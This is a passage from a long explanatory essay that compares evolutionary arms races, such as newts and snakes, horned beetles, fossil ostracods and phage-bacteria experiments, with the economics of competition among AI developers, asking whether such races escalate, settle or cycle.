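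Giving each species only one trait could bias the game toward or away from stability. A clam might thicken its shell against one predator and burrow deeper to escape another, so pressures that would cancel in a single trait can both produce change. But the game also omits trade-offs between traits, which Vermeij and Roopnarine consider widespread, and it includes no other costs. A species in the game stops changing because its neighbours' effects cancel, so the game supports stability for a different reason and doesn't test whether costs end arms races.

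### Long periods without change

Stronger evidence for stability comes from fossils. Slides from a Paleontological Society short course summarise 251 series of measurements, each following one trait through time, from 53 lineages including plankton, molluscs and mammals. A directional trend best described only 5 per cent of the series, a random walk 49 per cent and stasis 46 per cent. Larger compilations since then have classified a little over a third of series as stasis and about a tenth as sustained trends.

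In *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, Lieberman and Strotz (2025) defend the theory of punctuated equilibria, which holds that species stay much the same for most of their existence and change mainly in bursts when new species form. They conclude that studies since 2008 have found widespread stasis and only rare gradual change, and that most challenges to the theory come from new definitions of stasis rather than new data. The dispute is mostly about how to classify traits that wander or fluctuate. Sustained trends within a species are rare on either account, which counts against the view that competition produces continuous escalation.

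It doesn't follow that costs stopped the change. The series cover many kinds of trait, and rivals may never have competed over some of them. The samples may also be biased toward stability. De Lisle and colleagues argue that the record is restricted to lineages lucky enough to have lived on fairly stable peaks. Lineages whose peaks moved too far or too fast could have gone extinct before leaving a long series of fossils, so some competitions may appear to have settled only because the losers are missing from the data.

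Stability over a million years is compatible with Vermeij's rising trend over 500 million years if the increases came in short steps, or if powerful new species replaced older ones that had stopped changing. The fossil record is therefore much better evidence that competition settles for long periods than that it settles permanently.

Some biologists think stability is also normal among viruses and bacteria, the standard examples of fast arms races. In *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution*, Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado (2026) argue that the great genetic variety of the viruses that infect bacteria, often taken as a sign of continuous arms races, may belong to a stable system. They argue that samples from different moments only give an impression of progress, as the still pictures in a zoetrope, a nineteenth-century toy, seem to move. They accept that the virus behind COVID-19 was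 in a real race with its hosts during the pandemic, but consider this atypical of parasites and hosts that are well adapted to each other. If they are right, escalation may be most common soon after two opponents first meet.

Defenders of the Red Queen have narrowed their claim. Brockhurst and colleagues accept that competition alone rarely keeps species changing indefinitely, but hold that antagonists such as hosts and parasites can keep each other changing indefinitely when selection on both sides is about equally strong. Vermeij and Roopnarine also allow for races between such pairs, and between males competing for mates, but think the Red Queen "tires easily" because the rivals soon meet constraints. The two sides therefore disagree about how long the races last. Defenders can add that fossils preserve shells and bones, whereas much host-parasite evolution occurs in immune systems and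 in the molecules parasites use to enter cells.

The Red Queen alone also does poorly at explaining which groups gain and lose species. *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers* examined 250 million years of evolution in the group that includes crocodiles and their extinct relatives. Neither interactions between species nor changes in the physical environment dominated, and the balance between them varied with the animals' way of life. A race between species can therefore end because the climate changes, before either side reaches its best level.

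### A contest that settles

A simple model from economics shows how cost can stop a race and what determines where it stops. Two rivals buy levels x and y of the contested trait at a cost of c per unit. They compete for a prize worth V, and each gets a share in proportion to its level. The first rival is left with

V·x/(x + y) − c·x

If it raises x slightly, its share of the prize grows by V·y/(x + y)² for each unit added, and its costs grow by c. Going further pays until the two are equal:

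V·y/(x + y)² = c

The rivals are alike, so they stop at the same level. Putting y = x turns the left side into V/(4x), which gives

x = V/(4c)

For the two trees, with 100 units of light and 2 units used per metre of height, this is 12.5 metres. The trees approach it quickly if they take turns choosing their best height. When one stands at 5 metres, the other does best at 10.8. The first then does best at 12.4, and the second at 12.5. A tree that overshoots has a reason to cut back. If one stood at 20 metres, the other would do best at 11.6, and the first would then do better at 12.5 than at 20.

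The stopping point moves when the prize or the cost changes.

| Prize | Cost per unit | Level of each rival | Joint spending | Left for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 200 | 2 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The level doubles if the prize doubles or the unit cost halves. Joint spending is 2·c·V/(4c), or V/2, which is half the prize whatever the unit cost. If the unit cost falls, the rivals therefore spend as much as before and reach a higher level.

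If the unit cost halved every year, the level would double every year while spending stayed the same. The race would seem endless from the level alone, even though spending had settled. For the level to stop rising, the unit cost must stop falling and the prize must stop growing.

The level is less sensitive to both when each metre costs more than the one before. Suppose the total cost of growing to x metres is 0.08·x². The trees again stop at 12.5 metres, but doubling the prize now takes them to 17.7 metres instead of 25.

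The model can also settle with one rival permanently ahead. If each metre of height takes 1 unit of resources for the first tree and 2 for the second, they stop at 22.2 and 11.1 metres. The second grows no taller because the extra light would be worth less than the extra wood. Total resource use rises with the number of rivals. Together, n equal rivals use V·(n − 1)/n, so four use 75 per cent of the prize's value, although each reaches a lower level than either of two rivals would.

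### When the higher level takes everything

Competition among trees for light settles partly because a slightly taller tree gets only slightly more light. In *Arms races in evolution* (1983), the biologist Geoffrey Parker studied a harsher contest, in which the larger and better-armed animal wins the whole prize without a damaging fight. A given set of arms reduces an animal's fitness by the same amount whatever its opponent has.

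Earlier work on this game had shown that no exact level of arms is stable. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 2 per unit, two animals with 10 units each win half the time, so each gains 30 on average after subtracting 20 for its arms. An animal with 11 units would always beat one with 10 and would gain 78, so each does better by going just above the other. At 50 units the arms cost as much as the prize, so going higher would bring a loss, and an animal that is behind does best with no arms at all. Its opponent then needs almost none, and escalation can start again.

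Parker added chance to the model. Animals that invest the same amount may end up with different levels of arms, for instance because some find more food while growing. A little more investment then improves an animal's odds only slightly, and there is usually a single stable level of investment. In some cases there is still no stable level, depending on how much chance varies the results and how quickly costs rise.

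For example, suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 100 and the cost of investment rises steadily, so that one more unit costs about 5 for an animal that already has 10 units and about 10 for an animal that has 20. If each unit of advantage adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning, it is worth 5, and both animals stop at 10 units. Each has then spent 25 for an average return of 50. If luck matters less and each unit adds 10 points, both have a reason to continue to 20 units. Each has then spent 100 for an average return of 50, so either would do better by dropping out, and no shared level is stable.

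Parker also found that when males compete for females, the stable level of investment rises as fewer males hold the available females. Males should therefore be larger, relative to females, in species with bigger harems. When a prize is split among fewer winners, winning is worth more, so the race settles at a higher level of investment, if it settles at all.

### The settling view of AI

People who expect AI competition to settle start from the rising cost of progress. Developers can usually improve a model by training it with more computing, but each further gain of the same size tends to take several times as much computing as the last. Suppose it takes ten times as much, and the price of computing halves every two years. Four gains in eight years would then need 10,000 times the computing at a sixteenth of the price, so a company that began by spending $1 billion would need to spend $625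 billion.

Investors will supply such sums only while they expect to earn them back. They may overestimate the prize for years, and during that time spending can exceed what the contest model predicts. But if revenue falls short, lenders and shareholders will eventually want to put their money elsewhere. The companies could then keep competing on price, reliability and service while their models improve slowly.

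Companies also cannot expand quickly just by spending more, because new power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. When companies bid against each other for a limited supply, they raise the price for all of them. In the contest model, doubling the unit cost halves the level companies reach but leaves their joint spending unchanged.

Data could also be a constraint, since the supply of human-written text is limited and developers have already used much of what is easy to obtain. Models can produce their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This is harder for tasks such as managing people or judging business plans, where results arrive slowly and are difficult to score. On the settling view, progress might therefore slow in some abilities long before it slows in others.

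The argument is weakest where it assumes that costs mostly rise. Better methods can lower them, and people who expect escalation think that AI will help find those methods and that the rewards will grow too. Someone who expects competition to settle can accept all this and still expect the improvements to become smaller or rarer. The result would resemble the pattern Vermeij and Roopnarine describe in the history of life, in which long stable periods end when a new source of energy or a new way of using it becomes available.

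Whether competition settles also depends on how buyers and governments reward a small lead. If customers divide their spending among several good models, the competition resembles the contest between trees, and a stable level exists. If a slight lead brings most of the market or a decisive military advantage, the competition is closer to Parker's game, where there may be no stable level. Buyers often cannot tell which of two closely matched models is better, which reduces the value of a narrow lead and makes settling more likely.

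The argument does not establish the level at which AI capabilities would settle. That level could be near that of present systems or far above human ability in every field. Someone worried about very capable AI could therefore accept the whole economic case and be just as worried.

The benchmark record has risen steadily since 2024, with no sign of settling so far. This is a weak test of the settling view, because spending on computing was also growing over that period. A clearer test would come if spending stopped growing. On the settling view, capability would then improve only as fast as methods did, and methods would improve more slowly as researchers used up the easier ideas.

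## The case that races cycle, break down or restart

People who expect races to cycle, break down or restart doubt that the same rivals will keep competing in the same way, which arguments for escalation and for settling usually assume. They point out that one side can get so far ahead that the other's improvements stop mattering, or that a way of competing that takes fewer resources can make the old weapons useless. Competition can also use up so many resources that the rivals don't survive a change in conditions. On this view, how a race ends depends on who the rivals are and what they are competing for, and the race may start again later.

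### Escape by one side

The life-dinner principle suggests that prey should usually be ahead of their predators. Suppose that a rabbit that loses a chase loses all the offspring it could still have, while a fox loses only 1 per cent of its own. Extra speed that changes the result of one chase is then worth a hundred times as much to the rabbit. A fox takes part in many more chases than a rabbit does, which narrows the gap, but the rabbit still has more to lose in each one.

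One of the best-studied arms races in nature has gone the other way. The skin of *Taricha* newts, which live in western North America, contains tetrodotoxin, the poison also found in pufferfish. Nerve and muscle cells work by letting in sodium through tiny pores called sodium channels. Tetrodotoxin plugs these pores, which paralyses the animal. The most toxic newts carry up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people, yet common garter snakes eat them.

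In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (2008), Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie compared newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the poison in 383 newts and used earlier tests of 2,449 snakes, in which researchers injected the snakes with the poison and timed how fast they could still crawl. They then estimated how an average adult snake at each place would fare after eating a local newt. If the snake would still crawl at more than 85 per cent of its normal speed, the poison gave the newt no useful protection. If it would crawl at less than 15 per cent, the snake would be helpless or dead. When every newt at a place fell on the same side of the range between 15 and 85 per cent, Hanifin and colleagues called the two species mismatched, because small differences in poison or resistance would no longer affect which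 animals survived.

| Number of places | Newts | Snakes | Probable history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Some can slow or stop a local snake | Resistance roughly matches the local poison | A race is possible |
| 6 | Little or no poison | Little resistance, as in their ancestors | No race began |
| 4 | Moderately to highly toxic | The highest resistance known | The snakes escaped from a race |

Hanifin and colleagues found that the snakes were ahead at all ten mismatched places, and that none of the newts they studied were too toxic for the local snakes to eat. This appears to contradict the life-dinner principle, but poisonous prey are a known exception to it. The newts' poison may have strengthened selection on the snakes until they overtook the newts.

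The ten places are weaker evidence for escape than their number suggests. At six of them, there was probably never a race to escape from. The other four are in two regions, the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, and their snakes are related, so Hanifin and colleagues think escape happened only once or twice. A second species of garter snake, *Thamnophis couchii*, shows a similar pattern, and some of its southern populations include snakes that no local newt could harm.

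Escape may have been possible because a few mutations can make a snake much more resistant. Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Large-effect mutations generate trade-off between predatory and locomotor ability*, studied these mutations in the sodium channel of the snakes' muscles. They made three versions of the channel in frog eggs and measured how much poison it took to block half the channels. The version with four changes, common in resistant Californian snakes, took 260 times as much poison as the ancestral version, while the version with one of those changes took 1.3 times as much.

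The four changes also made the channel harder to open, which could weaken the muscles. Hague and colleagues looked for an effect on whole animals by comparing the genes of 77 newborn Californian snakes with their speeds on a small racetrack. Snakes with two copies of the highly resistant version were slower than those with the ancestral one. Among 95 newborn snakes from the Pacific Northwest, where the resistance mutations are less extreme, they found no such difference. The trade-off may therefore appear only late in the arms race. No one has recorded from the muscles of these snakes to confirm that the altered channel slows them.

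Resistance slows snakes, which makes them easier for birds to catch, so snakes that have escaped the race might benefit from losing some resistance. Hanifin speculated in National Geographic's *Immune snakes outrun toxic newts in evolutionary arms races* that snakes could lose enough for the newts to poison them again, which would restart the race. He and his colleagues had not seen this happen. If resistance and poison were both declining after an escape, some mismatched places should have had intermediate levels of both, but none did.

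It is also unclear how much the snakes drove the newts' evolution. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, studied 169 snakes and 138 newts from nine places in Washington and Oregon. Snake resistance closely followed the amount of poison in the local newts. But the best predictor of the newts' poison was how closely the newt populations were related, and snake resistance was a weaker predictor. The snakes have clearly adapted to the newts, but the newts may owe much of their poison to ancestry and surroundings. An arms race requires each side to influence the other's evolution, so these results make the newts and snakes a weaker example of one. The study did not cover California, where the apparent escapes occurred.

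An escape may also be hard to sustain. *Long-term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* presents a mathematical model in which neither side ever wins outright. As one side nears its best possible state, fewer mutations can improve it. The other side has been pushed away from its own best state, so more mutations would help it, and it begins to recover. However, the model assumes that the losing side still benefits from small improvements. At the four Californian sites, a slightly more toxic newt is no safer than any other, so snakes don't select for small increases in toxicity, and only a large jump would help the newts recover.

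### When weapons stop paying

Animals of the same species also lose arms races to rivals that refuse to fight in the usual way. Douglas Emlen, a biologist at the University of Montana, studies the horns, antlers, tusks and oversized claws that males use against each other. Emlen (2015), in *Extreme animal weapons*, proposed that such weapons are most likely to become extreme under three conditions:

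- Males compete intensely to reproduce.
- They depend on a scarce resource in a small area, such as a burrow, which one animal can defend.
- They fight one against one.

The third condition matters because a strong animal in a crowd can beat one rival and still lose the prize to another. Some dung beetle species dig tunnels under the dung, where a male can block the entrance and face one opponent at a time. Others roll balls of dung away and fight in the open. *The Evolution of Animal Weapons* (Emlen, 2008) describes a comparison of 45 genera in which large male horns had evolved only in lineages that dug tunnels. Two lineages had later lost their horns, and both had given up tunnelling. This is good evidence that the setting of a fight affects whether weapons give an advantage, although two losses are too few to rule out coincidence.

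Researchers at the University of Auckland tested the same idea in *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels* by making AI players fight each other in a war game. According to The Independent, players with better weapons had a large advantage in duels, but the advantage shrank as the number of rivals grew. The experiment isolated the effect of the number of opponents, which is difficult to do with living animals. It measured the advantage of better weapons but didn't let weapons evolve.

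Even where all three conditions hold, most males lack the resources to grow the largest weapons. A small male dung beetle would lose a fight at the tunnel entrance, so in some species he digs a side tunnel and mates with the female while the large male guards the front. Small males of other species pass as females, and Emlen calls both tactics cheating.

When other males sneak matings, growing horns can leave a male with fewer offspring even if he wins every fight. Suppose a horned male guards a burrow where a female lays 10 eggs, and growing horns reduces his offspring by the equivalent of 5. Without horns, he could father 2 by sneaking into other burrows. If sneaking males fertilise 1 of the 10 eggs in his burrow, he is left with 4, so he does better with horns. If they fertilise 4, he is left with 1 and would do better without horns. Selection would then favour smaller horns or none, whereas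 in a race that settles, horns would stay at the size beyond which further growth brought no net benefit. Similarly, in Parker's game, an animal that has fallen behind does best with no weapons.

In VICE's *Science Has Found the Biological Origin of Arms Races*, Emlen described a history of "gains and losses, gains and losses". Biologists compare related species to reconstruct which ancestors had large weapons, and in group after group they find lineages that lost them. Emlen concluded that arms races are cycles of rapid growth and collapse. But he said that biologists never see the ancient collapses happen and don't know what caused them. He drew on military history to suggest excessive cost, cheating and new technology as likely causes.

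Emlen's best example of new technology ending a race is the submarine, which could sink the largest and most expensive battleships. Similarly, medieval armour became heavier until longbows and muskets could pierce it. In the ancient Mediterranean, by contrast, a new weapon, the ram, started a race. Warships with rams fought more like duelling beetles, one on one, and navies built larger and larger ships. *III. Running its course*, an online summary of Emlen's book, extends the idea of cheating to guerrilla warfare, roadside bombs and cyberattacks, which let a weak side damage a strong one without matching its weapons.

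In The Key Reporter's *Winner of the 2015 Phi Beta Kappa Award in Science*, Emlen defends such comparisons by arguing that human weapons evolve separately from the people who use them. People copy and modify successful designs and abandon the others. The comparison is a good source of hypotheses, but Emlen drew his explanation for the collapse of animal weapons partly from human wars, so the beetles are not independent evidence that human arms races collapse for the same reasons. Emlen also thinks the comparison fails for nuclear weapons, because no animal has a weapon that could destroy its whole species if two individuals fought.

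### Competition that endangers the species

Competition within a species can favour traits that help a male against his rivals but make the species more likely to die out. Biologists disagree about how often this happens. Males that put a lot of energy into competing for mates have less left for survival, and if only a few of them breed, the species loses genetic variety. But if healthy males win most of the matings, harmful mutations disappear faster and the species may adapt better.

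Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, tested these predictions on species that went extinct. Ostracods are crustaceans with a hinged shell, usually about a millimetre long. In the group they studied, males have longer shells relative to height than females do, probably because the male's shell must hold a large sperm pump and other sexual organs. These organs can fill up to a third of his body (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2017, *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism*). The shells fossilise well, so researchers can use them to tell the sexes apart and estimate how much males invested in reproduction.

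The 2018 study followed 93 species through rocks in eastern Mississippi from about 84 to 66 million years ago. A species can be missing from a layer because it died out or because no one has found it there. To distinguish between these possibilities, Martins and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate survival from repeated sightings of marked animals. They fitted 576 models in which the chance of extinction depended on different combinations of factors, including how widespread a species was, which family it belonged to and how much the sexes differed.

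| Estimated male investment | Extinctions per species per million years | Expected duration of a species |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.64 | 1.6 million years |
| Lowest | 0.06 | 15.5 million years |

At these rates, a species with the highest investment had about a 53 per cent chance of surviving another million years, compared with about 94 per cent for one with the lowest. The tenfold difference in extinction rate is between these two extremes, so most species would have differed by less. Models in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3 per cent of the statistical support. Fossils from Alabama, several hundred kilometres away, gave a similar result.

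The study found that species with high male investment didn't last as long as others. This fits the idea that the investment left them vulnerable but doesn't prove it, and the study didn't show that male investment had escalated in the species that died out. It also doesn't show that weapons cause extinction, because living ostracods of this group give no sign of using their shells to fight rivals or attract females. The males probably compete through the amount of sperm they transfer or how well they transfer it.

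On weapons, the 2018 paper cites a study of living antelopes, cattle and their relatives that linked larger horns to a higher risk of extinction. Hasegawa and Arai (2017), in *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk*, found a similar link for ornaments, though only five of their 72 species were under threat. Studies of living species also have to use extinction risk as a proxy for extinction, and today that risk depends heavily on what people do.

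A species may also scale back before it dies out. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020) compared ostracods from before and after the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*. Very high male investment became less common, mainly because investment fell within the groups that survived. Very low investment also became less common, which a penalty on high investment alone would not explain.

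### Races that start again

An arms race can restart if the conditions that drove it return. In his book, Emlen describes the sticklebacks of Lake Washington, near Seattle. Bony plates protect these small fish from predators. While pollution made the water murky, predators had trouble seeing the fish, and few sticklebacks had full armour. After a clean-up cleared the water, heavily armoured fish became common again within decades.

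Vermeij (2011) finds restarts on a much larger scale, counting at least seven long, stepwise increases in predation, plant-eating, burrowing and related activities over the last 540 million years. Two of them fall in the Mesozoic, so the marine revolution of that era happened in two bursts. The first ran from the Late Triassic into the Early Jurassic, around 200 million years ago. The second began about 100 million years ago and produced 19 important innovations related to competition and predation.

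He attributes the bursts to warmth, rising oxygen and nutrients released by geological change. The spread of flowering plants then raised productivity further. Animals could support faster movement and stronger weapons, which put pressure on their enemies to respond. Vermeij and Roopnarine compare these changes to the conditions that allow human economies to grow, such as the discovery of a new fuel.

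Favourable conditions may not be enough to produce many innovations. Vermeij (2005), in *The Jurassic and Its Place in the History of Escalation*, dated the origins of many innovations, including powered flight in vertebrates and the ability of clams to cement themselves to rock. Most appeared in the Late Triassic or the Cretaceous and relatively few in the Jurassic, in between, even though he describes Jurassic geography and tectonics as favourable. Existing innovations spread and species multiplied, so he calls the Jurassic a time of consolidation. An account in which good conditions sometimes produce new weapons and sometimes spread old ones is hard to test unless it explains what made the difference.

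An arms race cycles only if the rivals lose some of their weapons or defenses between bursts of escalation. Without such losses, the bursts may just be steps in a long-run escalation. Mass extinctions are the most likely cause of these losses, because they can remove well-armed species and the enemies they had adapted to.

In the 1990s the palaeontologists Patricia Kelley and Thor Hansen examined tens of thousands of fossil shells from the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts for holes drilled by moon snails. Drilling was less common shortly before the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous and increased strongly after it. They found a similar but smaller pattern around an extinction about 34 million years ago. They proposed that the extinctions had removed the best-defended prey, so the snails could drill the survivors more easily until defences improved again. If they are right, the race runs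 in cycles, resuming after each extinction sets the prey back.

When Hansen, Kelley and colleagues later tested this explanation, they found little consistent evidence that well-defended species had been more likely to die out. The increase in drilling may instead have come from a change in which species were common, since a few hardy ones can dominate the seabed after a mass extinction. The fossils also all came from one part of the world. The drilling record shows that extinctions disrupted the relationship between snails and their prey, but it's weak evidence that the extinctions restarted an arms race from a lower level. The ratio of predator size to prey size rose over the whole period, so any setbacks did not cancel the long upward trend.

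### Bursts, new contests and exits in AI

If this view holds for AI, investment will come in bursts. When a new method or a cheaper source of computing loosens a constraint, companies rush to exploit it, and many spend more than they can earn back. Spending then falls until something else changes. AI has been through this before. Governments cut funding in the 1970s after early research disappointed them, and the market for expert systems (programs that applied rules written by human specialists) collapsed in the late 1980s. The current burst began around 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train neural networks that were far better than earlier programs at recognising images.

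The second prediction is that rivals will shift to a different kind of contest. A company can train a small model on the answers of a leading one and get much of its ability for a fraction of the cost. If customers find such models good enough, the leader pays for the research and its imitators take part of the reward, as sneaking males do. Companies might then compete on price, reliability or access to customers' data instead of capability. Imitation doesn't help anyone surpass the leader, though, so it undermines the race only if customers care little about the difference in capability.

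Emlen's conditions suggest that races are more likely to break down between companies than between states. Several companies compete for the same customers, who can switch suppliers or use more than one, so a lead is hard to defend. The rivalry between the United States and China is closer to a duel, with each facing one main opponent. If either believed that a lead in AI would bring lasting military superiority, it would also have a prize worth defending. By Emlen's reasoning, that race should become more extreme and harder to undercut with cheap imitations, although a weaker state could still attack the leader's computers or steal its models.

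The third prediction is that some competitors will leave suddenly. A company that has borrowed money or signed long contracts for computing must pay even if its revenue disappoints. It also has reason to keep spending while it can still win, so it may race at full speed until shortly before it gives up. The life-dinner principle suggests that companies that sell only AI will try hardest and take more risks, because they may not survive losing. A company with a large advertising or software business would lose only one of several sources of income, so it could more easily recover from losing and try again.

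If one company failed, the others would not necessarily slow down. They could hire its researchers and buy its chips, and they would have one fewer competitor for customers. One company might also escape the race, as the Californian snakes seem to have done, if it found a method the others could not match. But researchers change jobs and publish their ideas, so companies learn from each other much faster than newts evolve. The escape would probably be short unless the leader's AI sped up the company's research enough to keep the others from catching up.

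This view is hard to test while a race is going on, because its supporters can describe any rise as an unfinished burst. A fair test needs a prediction about spending. A sharp fall within a year or two, with several leading companies leaving, would support this view. If spending levelled off and the same companies kept competing for a decade, that would favour the view that races settle. Capability is a poor guide because it may not fall even if investment collapses. A beetle lineage that loses its horns has to evolve them again, but trained models and published methods remain when a company goes bankrupt. Each new burst of investment in AI could therefore start from the highest capability that the last one reached.

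## Do costs and resources decide the outcome? Experiments with bacteria and viruses

Researchers can rerun an arms race under different conditions using bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages. They cannot rerun the race between newts and snakes with a poison that burdens the newt less, or double a beetle lineage's food to see whether its horns keep growing. Most of the experiments with phages use ones that reproduce by bursting the cells they infect. Selection on both sides is strong, because a bacterium that cannot resist these phages dies and a phage that cannot enter a cell leaves no offspring.

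A typical experiment begins with a small tube of broth containing about 100 million bacteria of one strain and a smaller number of phages. Every two days the researchers move 1 per cent of the mixture to fresh broth. The bacteria go through about seven generations between transfers, or more than 200 in two months. The researchers run several tubes under the same conditions to see how much of the outcome is luck. They also freeze samples along the way for time-shift tests.

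Bacteria and phages usually compete over range. A bacterium's resistance range is the share of phages it can resist, and a phage's infectivity range is the share of bacteria it can infect. The race escalates when both ranges keep broadening.

### Races that stopped after one round

The first experiments of this kind, mostly with a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, produced very short races. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes in microbial communities*, put their length at between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles, where a full cycle is a new defence followed by a phage that overcomes it. In the shortest races, the bacteria became resistant and the phages did not respond. In the longest, the phages overcame the first defence but not the second.

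Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin explained this in 1985 by how much more easily bacteria can adapt. A phage must attach to a particular molecule on the cell's surface, and many different mutations let bacteria escape by altering or losing that molecule. The phage then needs a mutation that lets it attach to the altered molecule or use a different one, and such mutations are much rarer. For T4, one of the phages in these experiments, Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado cite an estimate that one would take more than seven years to appear.

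The phages would have benefited greatly from a new way into the cell, but the mutation they needed did not appear. These races stopped for lack of new variation, not because of cost, so a race can stop this way whatever the costs.

In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported a much longer race. They used a strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a sugar beet leaf and a phage called Φ2. Over hundreds of generations, the bacteria came to resist more and more kinds of phage, and the phages came to infect more and more kinds of bacteria. A helpful mutation would spread through one side's whole population, and then a mutation that restored the balance would spread through the other's.

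The asymmetry exists in this pair too, since Φ2 often needs several mutations to overcome a defence that the bacteria gained with one. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that the *E. coli* strain was a poor choice for studying long races because it had lived in laboratories for decades and had defects in a surface molecule that many phages attach to, while its phages had become specialists on that one strain. A later experiment with the same strain supports this explanation. A phage called lambda evolved the ability to attach to a second surface molecule, and that one innovation turned a race that would otherwise have looked finished into an extensive one.

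### The slowdown in longer races

The race between *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 slowed over time. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, followed the pair for longer and also tracked changes in the gene for the phage's tail fibre, which helps it attach to cells. The ranges broadened for the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, then levelled off as fluctuating selection replaced the arms race.

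This result partly supports two of the three positions on how arms races end. The level of the trait settled, but the types within the populations kept replacing each other.

Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing fitness disadvantage of being a generalist, meaning a bacterium that resists many phages or a phage that infects many bacteria. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* gives a good reason to doubt the main alternative explanation, that both sides had run out of useful mutations, as the phages of *E. coli* had. Some of the populations contained phages that could infect every bacterium in the tests, or bacteria that could resist every phage. Broader ranges were therefore possible, and these generalists would probably have taken over if breadth had carried no disadvantage.

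### What broad resistance costs

*P. fluorescens* resists Φ2 mainly by changing molecules in its outer surface. These changes impair the molecules' normal function, so the cell grows more slowly. *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions* (Poullain, Gandon and colleagues, 2008) found that individual phages with broad infectivity ranges also bear a cost.

If costs decide how a race goes, defences with different costs should lead to different races. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes a comparison of six phages that attacked the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* by different routes. Some attached to pili, the hair-like structures that the bacterium uses to move. A bacterium can resist these phages by making fewer pili, but it then moves less well. Selection fluctuated in these pairs,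 while the phages that attached to molecules in the outer membrane had arms races with the bacterium. This difference would be expected if cost matters, although the phages may have differed in other ways too.

The cost of resistance can also fall during an arms race. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* describes an experiment in which the bacteria were most resistant at the eighth transfer, when they were also the worst competitors. Later, after selection had begun to fluctuate, highly resistant bacteria appeared that competed well again. A cost may therefore stop escalation only temporarily. In this case the lower cost did not lead to a new arms race, perhaps because the pressure from phages had eased.

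### Ten times the nutrients

In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested more directly whether changing the resources changes the race, using *P. fluorescens* and Φ2. They kept six populations in rich broth and six in broth with a tenth of the added nutrients, each for 12 transfers, or 24 days.

The researchers froze samples at every second transfer. They later took 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each of the six samples from a population, which gave 120 of each. They tested every phage against every bacterium from the same population by putting a drop of phage on a layer of the bacteria and looking a day later for a clear patch of dead cells. That made 14,400 pairings per population and 172,800 in all.

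An earlier study of the same tubes had tested whole populations and found only that the arms race ran faster in rich broth. Testing individuals had an advantage, because a mixed sample of phages may infect many bacteria even if only a few of its members have broad ranges.

The new tests showed different kinds of coevolution in rich and poor broth. In five of the six rich populations, phages did better against bacteria from the past than against those from the future, as expected in an arms race. Only two of the six poor populations showed this pattern. In three of the others, both ranges changed significantly over time but in no consistent direction. Broadly resistant bacteria evolved in poor broth too, but bacteria with narrower resistance often replaced them. The breadth of resistance therefore rose and fell, as in Emlen's cycles of growth and collapse.

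A five-to-two split is weak evidence by itself. If nutrients made no difference and seven of the twelve populations were going to have an arms race anyway, chance would divide them at least this unevenly about one time in four. The finding is more credible because Harrison, Laine and others, in a separate experiment with the same pair, also found that both ranges broadened in rich broth.

#### Two ways in which nutrients act

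More nutrients can reduce the disadvantage of resistance, because a damaged cell surface does less harm when food is easy to get. They also support more bacteria and usually more phages, so the two meet more often and resistance prevents more deaths.

Suppose that phages kill 15 per cent of susceptible bacteria in each generation and that resistance reduces a bacterium's growth by 20 per cent. Resistant bacteria then leave fewer descendants than susceptible ones. If richer broth shrinks the growth reduction to 10 per cent, resistant bacteria leave more. They also leave more with the original 20 per cent reduction if larger populations bring phages and bacteria into contact more often, so that phages kill 30 per cent of the susceptible bacteria.

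An experiment that only adds nutrients cannot separate these two effects, so Lopez Pascua and colleagues built a mathematical model in which they could change one at a time. In the model, bacteria that resist more kinds of phage reproduce more slowly, and phages that can infect more kinds of host infect each kind less efficiently. Reducing these disadvantages and enlarging the populations each took the model through the same four outcomes.

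| Cost of resistance | Or size of populations | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Smallest | Both ranges shrink to the minimum |
| High | Small | Ranges stop at a middle level, or several types coexist |
| Low | Large | Ranges rise and fall in cycles |
| Lowest | Largest | Both ranges rise to the maximum |

The cycles occur because resistance broadens until it harms the bacteria more than it protects them. Bacteria with narrower resistance then do better, and so do phages that infect a narrower range of bacteria, because a broad range has drawbacks and is no longer needed. Once defences are low, broader infectivity becomes an advantage again, followed by broader resistance.

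In this model, the same process can settle, cycle or escalate depending on costs, so evidence for one outcome under some conditions is not evidence against the others elsewhere. Even the arms race ends in the model, at the broadest range it allows. *Host-parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity* (Best, Ashby and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar result with a wider set of models. Without costs, bacteria and phages that could evolve general resistance and infectivity evolved straight to their limits. With costs, they could stop at a middle level or cycle. Cycles could appear even when one parasite was better than another against every host, because stronger defences made infection rarer and so reduced the value of defence.

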